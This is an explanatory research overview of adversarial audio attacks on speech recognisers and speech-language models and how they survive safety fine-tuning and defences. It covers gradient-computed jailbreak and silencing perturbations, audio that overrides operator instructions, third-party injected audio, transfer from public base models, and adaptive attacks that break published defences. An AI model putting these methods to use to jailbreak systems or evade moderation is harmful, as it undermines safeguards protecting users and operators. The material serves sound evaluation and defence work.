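# Durability of adversarial audio attacks on speech-language models after safety fine-tuning and defences

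## What is an adversarial audio attack on a speech-language model?

An adversarial audio attack adds a small, computed disturbance to a recording to make a machine-learning model misbehave when it processes the recording. A person listening may notice a faint hiss or nothing at all. The model may transcribe a sentence nobody spoke, ignore its operator's instructions, or answer a request it would normally refuse. Researchers first built such attacks against speech recognisers, which only transcribe speech. Since 2024 they have also attacked speech-language models, which reply to speech or other audio much as a chatbot replies to typed text.

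Developers respond to these attacks by training the model further or by adding defences around it. Whether an attack still works afterwards depends a good deal on which parts of the model changed and what the attacker can see of those parts.

### From waveform to answer

A three-second question spoken into a phone reaches the model as a waveform, which is a list of 48,000 numbers at the common rate of 16,000 measurements a second. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps that follow. An audio encoder turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors, each summarising a short stretch of sound. An adapter then converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for text, and often shortens the sequence because speech produces far more vectors than the same sentence has words. The language model takes in the converted speech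 along with any written instructions and produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time.

Qwen2-Audio, an open model used in many attack studies, follows this plan closely. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder taken from the speech recogniser Whisper, a pooling layer that halves the length of the sequence, and a language model with seven billion parameters that writes the answer. The older alternative is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a text model reads it. A cascade loses tone of voice and passes recognition errors on to the text model. Unlike a speech-language model, however, it always produces a transcript that a text filter can check.

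Developers usually freeze the encoder after its own pre-training, train the adapter from scratch and sometimes tune the language model, according to Arora and colleagues. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) notes that many designs freeze both the encoder and the language model. Safety fine-tuning often updates only a small part of the model too. In *SpeechGuard* (2024), Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues froze the encoder and the language model's original weights, and trained only some convolution layers in the adapter, a few mixing weights and a set of LoRA matrices. That came to 27 million trainable parameters with a three-billion-parameter language model and 66 million with a seven-billion-parameter one, or about one per cent in each case.

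*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which keeps a large weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two much thinner matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes $(W + BA)x$ instead of $Wx$. After training, developers can add $BA$ to $W$, so the tuned model takes no more computation to run than the original (*BaLoRA*, 2026).

Safety fine-tuning may leave the encoder, the first component to process the audio, unchanged. Sometimes it does change the encoder, so a paper that reports a "safety-tuned" model without listing the trained parts omits information readers need.

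### How an attacker computes the disturbance

Write $x$ for the waveform, $F$ for the model and $y$ for the answer the attacker wants. The adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a second waveform of the same length, which the attacker adds to the first. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that shrinks as the model comes to treat $y$ as the likely answer. The attacker's problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

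Under the constraint, no number in the waveform may change by more than $\epsilon$. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) uses essentially this form against a speech recogniser, where $y$ is the false transcript.

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a harmful answer out of a model trained to refuse. The attacker doesn't have that answer to use as $y$, but can target just the opening of a compliant reply. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that a language model that begins with harmful output continues without further pushing. Peri and colleagues therefore target an agreement followed by a restatement of the request. A person or a judge model has to read the whole reply to identify harmful answers, because counting successful openings would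 include cases where the model then backs out, as one text model did when it swore at the user and added that it was kidding.

The standard way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker runs the model on the recording, then works backwards through the language model, adapter and encoder to compute the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each of the 48,000 numbers changed slightly. The attacker shifts every number by a small fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss, pulls back any that have gone past $\epsilon$ (the projection), and repeats. Some studies skip the projection. Peri and colleagues did so in *SpeechGuard* because their perturbations stayed quiet without it, so the paper's loudness figures are results of the attack rather than limits set beforehand.

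This works because the waveform is, for practical purposes, continuous. Each sample in a 16-bit recording can take 65,536 values, so the attacker can nearly always make a small change in the useful direction. Text is discrete, so following a gradient away from one word usually leads to a point that matches no word, and the attacker has to search through combinations of words instead.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing attacks through text and images. They tested two published text attacks on GPT-2, a small text model, using puzzles that brute force had already shown to be solvable. The better attack solved 11% of them when held to the original number of tokens. Their own white-box attacks through images, which are continuous like sound, succeeded on every vision-language model they tried. Text attacks have improved since, and these results come from images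 rather than audio, but the underlying reason also applies to speech, as Peri and colleagues explain.

### How quiet is the attack?

Studies of speech-language models commonly report loudness as a signal-to-perturbation ratio, the energy of the speech relative to the energy of the perturbation, in decibels:

$$\text{SPR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

Every ten decibels is a factor of ten in energy, so at 60 dB the speech has a million times the energy of the perturbation. A higher ratio means a quieter perturbation. This example is realistic, since the fresh white-box attacks in *SpeechGuard* average slightly above 60 dB.

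Older decibel figures are easy to misread. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports a mean distortion of −31 dB, which compares the loudest point of the perturbation with the loudest point of the recording. The figure is negative because the perturbation comes first in the comparison. Reversing the sign does not give a signal-to-perturbation ratio, because the figure still compares only the loudest points.

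Two attacks with the same energy ratio can differ a lot in audibility, because a loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies. Qin and colleagues used this effect, called auditory masking, to place perturbations where the speech would cover them.

### From false transcripts to harmful answers

This line of work began with attacks on speech recognisers. Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings, picked ten wrong transcripts for each, and made the recogniser DeepSpeech output the exact wrong text every time. They computed these white-box attacks afresh and fed the altered files straight into the model, with no loudspeaker or microphone in between. A year later, Qin and colleagues attacked a stronger recogniser, Lingvo, with perturbations that listeners could barely detect, and separately built versions that kept working after simulated room echo. They did not fully achieve attacks that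 worked when played in a physical room. In 2024, *SpeechGuard* presented what its authors believed was the first jailbreak study of combined speech and language models. By May 2026, a survey by Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, cited about a dozen papers on computed perturbations alone.

An attack on a speech recogniser succeeds when it causes a wrong transcript. Researchers check whether the transcript exactly matches the attacker's text, or report the word error rate (transcription errors divided by words spoken, which can exceed 100%). People also use speech-language models to transcribe, so these models can fail in the same way. But an attack on a speech-language model can also succeed by getting it to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, or to disregard its instructions.

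In a jailbreak, the attacker is typically the user, who has no one to hide the attack from, so an audible perturbation works as well as an inaudible one. Stealth matters more when a third party plants an instruction in audio, such as a voicemail or a video, that an honest user later plays to an assistant. Carlini and colleagues draw this distinction between a malicious user and a malicious third party. It matters when judging a defence that only forces attacks to become louder, because such a defence may protect the honest user but does much less against a user who is deliberately trying to break the model.

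Ma and colleagues studied attacks that override a model's instructions by placing a short piece of computed audio before the speech. One version made the model perform a different task from the one in its written prompt. Another made it output nothing, which could help a speaker evade automated moderation. They computed the silencing audio with full access to each of two undefended open models, then tested it on recordings they had not used to compute it. A 3.2-second segment silenced Qwen2-Audio on all of them. On Granite-Speech, the success rate was 98.5% when the model picked the likeliest token at each step, but 46% when it kept several candidate answers and chose among them at the end. Many papers mention how the model chooses its output only in passing.

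### Attacks that need no computed perturbation

Many audio jailbreaks don't use gradients. An attacker can read out a persuasive story in which the harmful request seems justified, or speak the request in another accent, language or emotional tone. Ordinary audio effects such as echo, compression or a change of speed sometimes work too. Feng and colleagues group these attacks by whether they change the words, the manner of speaking or the signal. The signal group also includes computed perturbations, and another group covers attacks on the model's internal representations.

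The separation matters because a defence can stop one kind of attack and barely touch another. Feng and colleagues ran several attacks, none of them a computed perturbation, on ten open models. The attacker could only send audio and read replies. With no defence, jailbreak prompts simply read aloud drew unsafe answers to 17.6% of harmful requests, and an input filter called VoiceShield cut that to 0.4%. Varying the accent, emotion, age and other features of the voice succeeded on 45.8% of requests, and the same filter left it at 44.1%. (The second attack counts as a success if any one of many attempts works, so its rate is not directly comparable with the first. The before-and-after comparison within each attack is fair.)

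A written warning in the model's prompt worked far better than the filter against the varied voices, cutting their success rate to 9.8%. It worked less well than the filter against the prompts read aloud, which still succeeded on 7.3% of requests. The warning also raised the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses, from 17.1% to 46.1%.

These percentages do not measure how well the filter or the warning would work against PGD. Likewise, a defence that removes a faint computed signal would not obviously work against an attack that relies on a well-told story.

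### What the attacker can see, and what can be reused

PGD uses the gradient, which is computed from the model's weights. An attack made with full access to both is a white-box attack, and anyone can mount one against a model whose weights are public. If a commercial system only accepts audio and returns answers, attackers can instead compute the perturbation on a surrogate model they can inspect, then play the resulting audio to the target. This tends to work best when the two models share an architecture, so the public base model of a fine-tuned system is an obvious choice of surrogate.

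Most perturbations are made for one recording. A universal perturbation is meant to work on many recordings or prompts, so the attacker does the heavy computation only once. Ma and colleagues recount that early universal perturbations had to line up in time with the speech they covered. A segment played before the speech avoids that. Making a universal perturbation may still require knowledge of the model. The segments that Ma and colleagues tested are universal across recordings, but computing them took white-box access.

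An attack's durability matters when its audio is reused after the model changes. The old audio may fail on the new version even though the same attacker would succeed by starting again. Replaying old audio therefore tests whether an existing attack still works, while computing a fresh or defence-aware attack tests whether the new version can still be attacked.

### Safety fine-tuning and adversarial training

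Safety fine-tuning is further training on harmful requests paired with refusals. The requests may be typed or spoken by a synthetic voice, and developers usually mix in harmless instructions so that the model stays useful. Peri and colleagues combined harmful and harmless requests in 160,000 spoken examples, about 150 hours of audio. Large developers add preference training, which rewards answers that people judge better. All of this training uses ordinary audio or text, so the model learns to refuse harmful questions as people would normally ask them. The training objective doesn't cover the nearby waveforms $x + \delta$ that an attacker searches for. Carlini and colleagues made the same criticism of alignment methods in general, and thought them unlikely to remove the risk from optimised inputs.

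Adversarial training puts those waveforms into the training set. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) frames it as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\,y_{\text{safe}}\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{\text{safe}}$ for the correct answer, which for a harmful request is a refusal. The inner problem is to find the perturbation that does the most damage, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights so that it does less. The developer runs an attack such as PGD on each training example, replaces the original with the attacked version, and then trains as usual. This takes a lot of compute because every training step includes a whole attack. In 2024 Peri and colleagues considered the method impractical for large language models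 for this reason. By 2025 Alexos and colleagues had applied it to a speech-language model built on a fairly small language model, and according to Feng and colleagues the result was safer than with standard alignment. How far that safety extends depends on the inner attack, because the model trains only on the perturbations that the developer's search finds.

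## What does it mean for an attack to survive, and how is survival measured?

If a developer reports that safety fine-tuning cut attack success on a speech-language model from 90% to 10%, the drop could mean that the old adversarial audio stopped working, or that new attacks built from scratch against the updated weights mostly failed. The second result would be much better news, but researchers can call either one "robustness", and readers can't tell from the percentage alone which one it is.

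### Four tests behind one word

The easiest test to run is a replayed attack. The researcher creates adversarial audio using the old model, changes the model, and plays the same files again. This represents an attacker who knows the old model but nothing about the new one, as when a harmful recording is already in circulation, or when someone has only the public base model and sends audio made on it to a company's private fine-tuned version. A low success rate shows only that most of these files no longer work, because a perturbation fitted closely to one set of weights can fail on another set that is just as vulnerable to new attacks.

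An attacker may also obtain the updated weights and run the same attack program again. A fresh attack that ignores the defence tests this case, in which the attacker has full access to the model but hasn't looked into what the developer changed. If it rarely succeeds, the standard attack no longer works at its usual settings, but an easy change to the attack may still make it work. For example, many audio jailbreaks push the model to begin its reply agreeably, and a developer could train the model to refuse even after such an opening. The attacker would then need a different target, which the standard program would never try.

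Run-time defences such as input filters make these two tests harder to tell apart. A researcher may compute new audio with the filter switched off, then play it with the filter on. This is closer to a replay than to a fresh attack, because the researcher did not fit the audio to the filtered system.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. This represents a determined attacker with an open-weight model, or anyone who studies the defence after it is published. A low success rate after a serious attempt is the best evidence any of these tests can give that a defence works, but it covers only the attacks that the researchers thought of and had the resources to try.

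The remaining test suits companies that keep their tuned weights private. The attacker knows the training method and uses it to build a surrogate model with the same defence. If attacks developed on the surrogate rarely succeed against the company's model, secrecy protects the system against surrogates of that quality. A surrogate trained on more similar data might produce stronger attacks, and the test doesn't measure how the system would hold up if the weights leaked.

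The same model can have very different results on these tests. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a defended Polish speech recogniser had a word error rate of 24.2% on audio replayed from the base model, 44.1% on audio from a surrogate that copied the defence, and 57.5% under a fresh white-box attack.

### What counts as success

The attack success rate is the share of attacked clips that produce the attacker's outcome. Peri and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful only if the answer was both unsafe and relevant to the question. Their safety rate is the share of harmful requests that drew a safe answer, whether or not it was relevant. An unsafe but irrelevant answer counts toward neither rate, so the two may not add up to 100%.

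The difference matters when a model misunderstands speech. One of their models, asked about laundering money, replied with general remarks about lending it. That answer counts as safe even though the model did not refuse. They also tested SpeechGPT, a public speech-language model, on harmful questions without any attack. When the questions were spoken, 61.3% of its answers were safe, but only 43.9% were both safe and relevant. When they typed the questions, 97.8% of its answers were relevant, compared with 73.9% for speech, so much of the gap probably comes from misunderstood speech. A change that makes a model worse at understanding speech could therefore raise its safety rate without teaching it to refuse.

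For transcription, the word error rate adds up three kinds of mistake:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}.$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words spoken. Insertions can push the rate past 100%. If someone says five words and the model writes twelve unrelated ones, that makes five substitutions and seven insertions, or a word error rate of 240%. A few transcripts with many insertions can therefore raise the average a lot. The measure also weights all mistakes equally, so a high figure doesn't show that an attacker could make the model write a chosen sentence.

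Researchers can also measure how much effort or noise an attack needs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, gave two common definitions of robustness. The first is the quantity that adversarial training tries to lower, the worst damage possible within a fixed limit on the perturbation. The second is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the attack succeed:

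$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x'\in A_{x,y}} \mathcal{D}(x,x')\Big].$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct output, $x'$ the altered input, $\mathcal{D}$ the distance between $x$ and $x'$, and $A_{x,y}$ the set of altered inputs that succeed. For audio, the first means capping the attack's loudness and reporting the success rate, and the second means reporting how loud a successful attack had to be.

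Computing either quantity exactly is usually infeasible because it requires finding the best possible attack on every clip. The damage a real attack does is a lower bound on the worst case, and the quietest perturbation it finds is an upper bound on what an attacker needs. A weak attack will therefore make any model look robust on both measures.

Models with nearly the same attack success rate can differ in how many steps an attack needs. Fresh white-box attacks by Peri and colleagues succeeded within 100 steps on 93% to 97% of initially safe clips for each of four safety-tuned models. On the models built on Mistral, 80% of the successful attacks took fewer than 20 steps. Reaching the same share took up to 40 steps on the models built on the smaller Flan-T5, which makes them somewhat harder to break, though the extra steps would make little difference to a patient attacker.

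### How much of the effect remains

A raw success rate mixes the effect of the attack with mistakes that the model makes anyway. Fine-tuning can change both. Retained effect separates them by subtracting the error rate on clean audio before making the comparison:

$$R=\frac{E^{\text{after}}_{\text{attacked}}-E^{\text{after}}_{\text{clean}}}{E^{\text{before}}_{\text{attacked}}-E^{\text{before}}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

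$E$ can be the word error rate or, for jailbreaks, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. "Before" and "after" mean before and after the model was changed. A value of 1 means the attack adds as much damage as it did before the change, and 0 means it adds none.

In an invented example, a developer has 100 recordings of harmful requests. The original model answers 10 of them harmfully with no attack and 90 under a white-box attack. The developer then safety-tunes the model and runs three tests on the same 100 requests.

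| Harmful answers per 100 clips (invented) | Before tuning | After tuning | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 | 5 | – |
| Old audio, replayed | 90 | 10 | 5/80, or about 0.06 |
| Fresh attack | 90 | 85 | 80/80, or 1.00 |

The developer could claim from the replayed audio that tuning removed 94% of the attack's effect. But rerunning the attack on the new weights still gets harmful answers to 85 requests, down from 90. Harmful answers to clean audio fell by the same number, so the attack still adds as many as before.

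The replay result still has some value if the main danger is one recording that thousands of people are copying. Making that recording fail on most requests helps until somebody makes a new one, which might take an afternoon if the model's weights are open.

Retained effect is unstable when the original attack did little, because the denominator is small. It can also fall while the model becomes less safe. Suppose later training left the invented model answering 60 of the 100 requests harmfully without an attack and 95 with one. Retained effect would drop to 35/80, or 0.44, because the model already answered most requests harmfully without the attack. A paper that reports the ratio should also report all four error rates.

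### Controls

Researchers need to compare the old and new models on the same clips, because some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others, and so that they can track each recording from one model to the other. In the invented example, replaying the old audio drew harmful answers to 10 requests, but the tuned model answers 5 requests harmfully even without that audio. If those 5 are among the 10, the old audio is responsible for only the other 5.

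Random noise of equal energy tests whether an attack works because of how its perturbation was computed. Peri and colleagues added random noise to their clips at 30 dB and 60 dB below the speech. On their own four models, the noise drew unsafe responses to between 0.3% and 7.3% of the clips that had initially been answered safely, far below the rate for the fresh white-box attack. The attack's perturbations averaged 62 to 68 dB below the speech, so the comparison is fair because even the quieter noise was slightly louder than the attack.

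On SpeechGPT, by contrast, noise produced jailbreaks on 20.3% of clips at 30 dB and 22.2% at 60 dB. Adversarial audio replayed from two other models did so on only 6.3% and 10.4%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because noise was tried three times on each clip and counted as successful if any try worked. If the tries were independent, a single one would have succeeded about 7% or 8% of the time, which is close to the rates for the replayed audio. The replayed audio may simply have worked as a kind of noise.

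The number of tries also matters when researchers reuse a perturbation on a different request. Peri and colleagues tried ten perturbations on each request, all taken from successful attacks on other requests, and counted the request as a success if any of the ten worked. On their Mistral model with extra safety tuning, this succeeded for 7.9% of requests, compared with 5.0% or 7.3% for three tries with noise, depending on the noise level. They describe the reused perturbations as slightly more successful than noise, but the difference could easily be due to the larger number of tries.

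It's also odd that the quiet hiss made SpeechGPT comply about as often as the loud one did, even though the loud one carries a thousand times the energy. The model's responses may have been so unstable that almost any change to the audio turned some refusals into answers. Playing the untouched clip several times would help test this, because a model that picks its words partly at random can refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

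Many studies count only clips that the model answered safely before the attack, so that the attack isn't credited with harmful answers the model would have given anyway. But this filter leaves each model with a different set of clips. Of 360 recordings, Peri and colleagues kept 302 for the Mistral model with extra safety tuning and 158 for SpeechGPT. (The 158 matches the share of SpeechGPT's answers that were both safe and relevant, so the filter seems to have removed irrelevant answers too.) The clips that remain for a weak model are the ones it handles best, which can make it look better than it is.

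A model can also give a single safe answer by chance. When its answers vary from run to run, some borderline requests pass the filter and later get unsafe answers for reasons unrelated to the attack. To compare a model before and after tuning, it makes more sense to use the requests that both versions reliably refuse without an attack, and to report results for the full set as well.

### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

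PGD uses gradients to find harmful perturbations. A defence can make those gradients uninformative without removing the perturbations, so the attack fails and the model appears robust.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine image-classifier defences that had been accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and were claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design made the gradient unusable. Some included a step with no meaningful gradient, some added randomness, and others ran so many computations in a row that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the limits each defence's paper had set. These attacks used smooth substitutes for the steps that blocked the gradient, and averaged over many random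 draws where the defence was random.

Adversarial training did not have this problem. An adversarially trained model under attack still correctly classified 47% of images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. This was a real gain, though well short of a solution.

Athalye and colleagues also listed checks for whether an attack is failing because the defence obscures the gradients rather than because the model is robust. Failing any of these checks suggests obscured gradients. An attack that takes many small steps should beat one that takes a single step. Raising the perturbation limit should raise the success rate, and removing it should bring the rate to 100%. Random guessing shouldn't find perturbations that the gradient search misses. A white-box attack should do at least as well as one without access to the weights.

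The last of these is particularly useful for studies of survival. If old audio succeeds more often on a tuned model than a fresh white-box attack does, the fresh attack is almost certainly faulty, because an attacker with full access could always have played the old audio. Running both tests is an easy way to catch a broken evaluation.

### Testing against someone who knows the defence

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues turned these lessons into general rules. Researchers should first state a threat model, meaning the attacker's goals, knowledge and limits. They should then assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, an old security rule called Kerckhoffs' principle. A defence may depend on a secret if the secret is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by sending queries. Noise drawn afresh for every recording can meet that standard. The hidden weights of a fine-tuned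 model meet it less well, because replacing them means retraining the model.

Researchers who propose a defence have to try to break it themselves. Running published attacks at their default settings isn't enough, because those attacks were developed against older defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) demonstrated how to build attacks tailored to each of thirteen defences. They read each paper for reasons the defence might fail, studied the source code for further ideas, and built attacks to test them. They were judging whether the original tests had been adequate, and did not claim that the defence techniques had no merit.

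Labelling an attack "adaptive" has become a formality. A revised version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through the 2019 checklist item by item, and under adaptive attacks it lists one designed for the paper's own model and two general-purpose attacks. Readers need to know what the researchers changed in response to the defence and why they expected the change to help.

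Evaluations of language models have repeated many of the earlier mistakes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions that a third party hides in material the model reads. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. They had typically replayed fixed lists of known attacks or run generic attacks with little computation. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences. Two defences that add instructions or markers to the prompt had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time.

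These were text attacks, so the percentages don't apply to audio, and the methods don't transfer directly either. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommended other kinds of search, while in audio the gradient is usually the attacker's best tool. If anything, this difference should make researchers more suspicious of an audio defence that has been tested only on old attack recordings.

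One fair objection to always requiring the strongest possible attack is that a company may still benefit from a defence that turns a one-minute attack into a day's work. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. The objection is a reason to report the steps and computing time an attack needed, but not to leave out the adaptive attack.

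The value of a replay test depends on the purpose of the study. Carlini and colleagues considered tests against attackers who don't know about the defence to be "necessary but not sufficient", and of very limited use. They are right when a study claims that a model resists attack. But they also accepted that a study's purpose should shape its method, and a company may have a narrower purpose, such as finding out whether last month's malicious recording still works on this month's model. Replaying the recording answers that question directly, which an adaptive attack wouldn't do.

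## Does audio made against one model still work on a fine-tuned version?

Audio made against one speech recogniser usually still works on a fine-tuned version. A perturbation computed on a public recogniser can ruin the transcripts of a private version fine-tuned for a particular language, even after a thousand hours of further training. Developers can remove most of this damage through training, but an attacker who copies the defence can restore a good part of it. Researchers have run far fewer such tests on speech-language models, and in those, jailbreak audio made on one model only occasionally worked on another.

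### Replaying audio from a public recogniser

An organisation that needs transcripts in Polish often downloads a public speech recogniser, fine-tunes it on its own recordings and keeps the new weights private. Nafez and colleagues measured how much keeping the weights private protects the model against adversarial audio.

They started from four public base models. Two are versions of Whisper, which generates its transcript one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it. The other two, Wav2Vec2 and MMS, label short frames of audio and assemble the transcript from the labels. The team fine-tuned each model separately on about 30 hours of volunteers' speech in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, producing twelve fine-tuned models. They then used only the base model to compute a perturbation for every clip in about four hours of test speech per language, and gave the perturbed clips unchanged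 to the fine-tuned version.

The perturbations were 27 dB quieter than the speech, so they carried about one five-hundredth of its energy. On the Polish clips, an automatic measure of intelligibility stayed close to its maximum. A listener might notice a faint, steady hiss in the pauses between words.

The twelve fine-tuned models had a mean word error rate of 16.4% on clean speech and 92.6% on the replayed audio. Ordinary noise raised error rates far less. When Nafez and colleagues mixed a babble of voices into the Polish test clips at about sixteen times the energy of the perturbations, the error rate of the fine-tuned Whisper-Medium rose from 9.6% to 12.9%, compared with 86.7% on the replayed audio. Wav2Vec2's error rate rose more with the babble, from 12.2% to 22.6%, but this was still far below its 86.2% on the replayed audio.

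Nafez and colleagues describe the replayed attack as close to white-box strength. That is plausible, but they compare it with fresh white-box attacks only on models with a defence. For models fine-tuned without a defence, they use the replay results as a lower bound on what a white-box attacker could do.

The attacks were untargeted, meaning that any wrong transcript counted as a success. The errors differ by recogniser. Whisper tends to insert text. Once the perturbation has disturbed its internal representation of the sound, it may repeat itself in a loop or write fluent sentences unrelated to the recording. In one example, a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late came out as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching. The transcript alone would give a reader no reason to suspect a problem. Wav2Vec2 and MMS mostly lose or garble words, and their errors stay near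 the part of the recording that caused them. Their error rates can also exceed 100%, because they sometimes split one word into several fragments and each extra fragment counts as an insertion.

An attacker could use this to keep speech out of a keyword search, a moderation system or a compliance log. It would also damage a cascade that uses a recogniser fine-tuned from a public model. Neither use requires the attacker to choose what the transcript says.

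### Does more training wear the attack out?

Thirty hours is little training data for a modern recogniser, and the old audio may well stop working as further fine-tuning moves the model away from its base. To test this, Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper-Medium and Wav2Vec2 in a single pass through a separate collection of about a thousand hours of Polish parliamentary speech. They saved a copy of each model at 30 hours and then at 100-hour intervals, and replayed the audio made against the base models to every copy.

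Transcription of clean audio kept improving, but the word error rate on the replayed audio fell by only four or five percentage points between 30 and 1,000 hours, ending at about 82%. The test covers two models and one language, but the comparison is well controlled because the copies come from the same training run and were tested on the same held-out speech.

The team also fine-tuned Whisper-Medium on Finnish and Vietnamese, using roughly two and a half hours of original recordings for each. Under attack, the error rates were 96.3% and 94.3%, respectively. Because the languages differ, these figures are only roughly comparable with the Polish results. Still, with amounts of data ranging from more than two hours to a thousand, there is little sign that ordinary fine-tuning data removes the vulnerability.

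### How much of the damage remains

Retained effect, defined in the previous section, allows for the fact that fine-tuning also improves clean transcription. For Whisper-Medium in Polish, a fresh white-box attack on the base model raised the word error rate from 15.3% to 118.1%, which is 102.8 points of damage. After plain fine-tuning, the same audio raised it from 9.6% to 86.7%, or 77.1 points. Then

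$$R=\frac{86.7-9.6}{118.1-15.3}=\frac{77.1}{102.8}\approx 0.75 .$$

Three quarters of the damage survived fine-tuning. The same calculation on the mean figures for all twelve models gives 0.68, with individual values ranging from 0.45 for the newer Whisper model (Large-V3-Turbo) in Portuguese to 1.03 for Wav2Vec2 in Portuguese. Fine-tuning Wav2Vec2 cut its error rate by about ten points on clean audio but only seven on attacked audio, so the audio made against the original model did slightly more damage than before.

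The low values for Whisper probably overstate how much fine-tuning helped. Under attack, the Portuguese base model had a word error rate of 158.6%, which includes a lot of invented text, while its fine-tuned version had 75.8%. The error rate fell by more than half, but a transcript with three quarters of its words wrong is about as useless as one with twice as many errors.

The retained effect also depends on how errors are counted. Nafez and colleagues report character error rates, which count wrong letters, as well as word error rates. For Whisper-Medium in Polish after plain fine-tuning, the retained effect is about 0.56 by character error rate, compared with 0.75 by word error rate. A word with one wrong letter counts as a full error in the word error rate but adds little to the character error rate, so fine-tuning partly worked by turning complete nonsense into misspelt words.

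### Training against the old audio

In standard adversarial training, the developer computes each attack on the current version of the model. Across the twelve models, this training reduced the mean word error rate on replayed audio from 92.6% to 42.8%, but raised the error rate on clean audio from 16.4% to 20.3%. For Whisper-Medium in Polish, doubling the length of training only reduced the error rate on attacked audio from 44.0% to 41.5%.

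Nafez and colleagues think this method is too demanding. It is meant to make the model resist every perturbation that would currently hurt it, but an attacker who has only the public model can't find most of those. The defender knows which public model the attacker will use and can compute in advance the ones the attacker could find.

Their first change is therefore to generate the training attacks on the fixed base model. Write $\mathcal{L}_b$ for the loss of the base model and $\mathcal{L}_t$ for the loss of the model under training. For each clip $x$ with transcript $y$, the developer finds

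$$\delta_{\text{base}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_b(x+\delta,\,y),$$

and then adjusts the new model's weights to lower $\mathcal{L}_t(x+\delta_{\text{base}},\,y)$. Standard adversarial training would put $\mathcal{L}_t$ in both places. With $\mathcal{L}_b$ in the first, the search always runs against a model that doesn't change, and it produces the kind of audio the attacker will send.

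This simple change accounts for most of the improvement on replayed audio. For Whisper-Medium in Polish, the error rate on attacked audio fell to 22.4%, half the rate with standard adversarial training, and the error rate on clean audio was also lower.

The second change concerns what happens inside the model. Clips with more transcription errors also tended to show a larger shift in the encoder's output between the clean and the attacked version. So Nafez and colleagues added a penalty on that shift:

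$$\frac{1}{d}\,\big\|h_t(x+\delta)-h_b(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Here $h_t(x+\delta)$ is the new model's internal representation of the attacked clip, $h_b(x)$ is the base model's representation of the clean clip, and $d$ is the number of values compared. Adding and subtracting $h_t(x)$ shows what goes into the difference:

$$h_t(x+\delta)-h_b(x)=\big[h_t(x+\delta)-h_t(x)\big]+\big[h_t(x)-h_b(x)\big].$$

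The first bracket is the shift caused by the attack, and the second is the change fine-tuning made to the representation of clean speech. The penalty pulls the attacked clip's representation toward the base model's representation of the clean clip, which stays fixed.

The team found that the base model's clean representation was a better reference for the attacked clip than the new model's own. In the full method, Whisper-Medium's error on attacked Polish audio was 28.4% without any penalty, 26.6% with the new model's own clean representation as the reference and 24.2% with the base model's. When using the new model's own representation, the team held the clean side fixed during each update, because a model that could move both sides might satisfy the penalty by making all its representations alike, which would make them useless for transcription.

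The penalty makes the representations steadier, but transcription accuracy doesn't improve in proportion. For Wav2Vec2 in Polish, the measured sensitivity of the encoder's output to the perturbation fell by about 90%, while the word error rate under attack fell only from 26.5% to 24.8%. For Whisper-Medium, sensitivity fell by about two thirds and the error rate by four percentage points.

The third change deals with attackers who know about the first two. They can fine-tune a surrogate model in the same way and use it to compute perturbations that don't match those in the defender's training set. Nafez and colleagues therefore made some of the training perturbations with a mixture of two gradients. The search for each perturbation starts by mostly following the base model's gradient, then gives increasing weight to the gradient of the model being trained, until the two are weighted equally.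 This is meant to favour perturbations that work on both models, since a transferable attack must work on more than one.

In the full method, TransferBreaker, the developer picks one of the two kinds of perturbation at random at each training step. The model then trains simultaneously on its error on the clean clip, its error on the attacked clip and the penalty. Across the twelve models, error averaged 27.8% on attacked clips and 18.9% on clean clips, both lower than with standard adversarial training.

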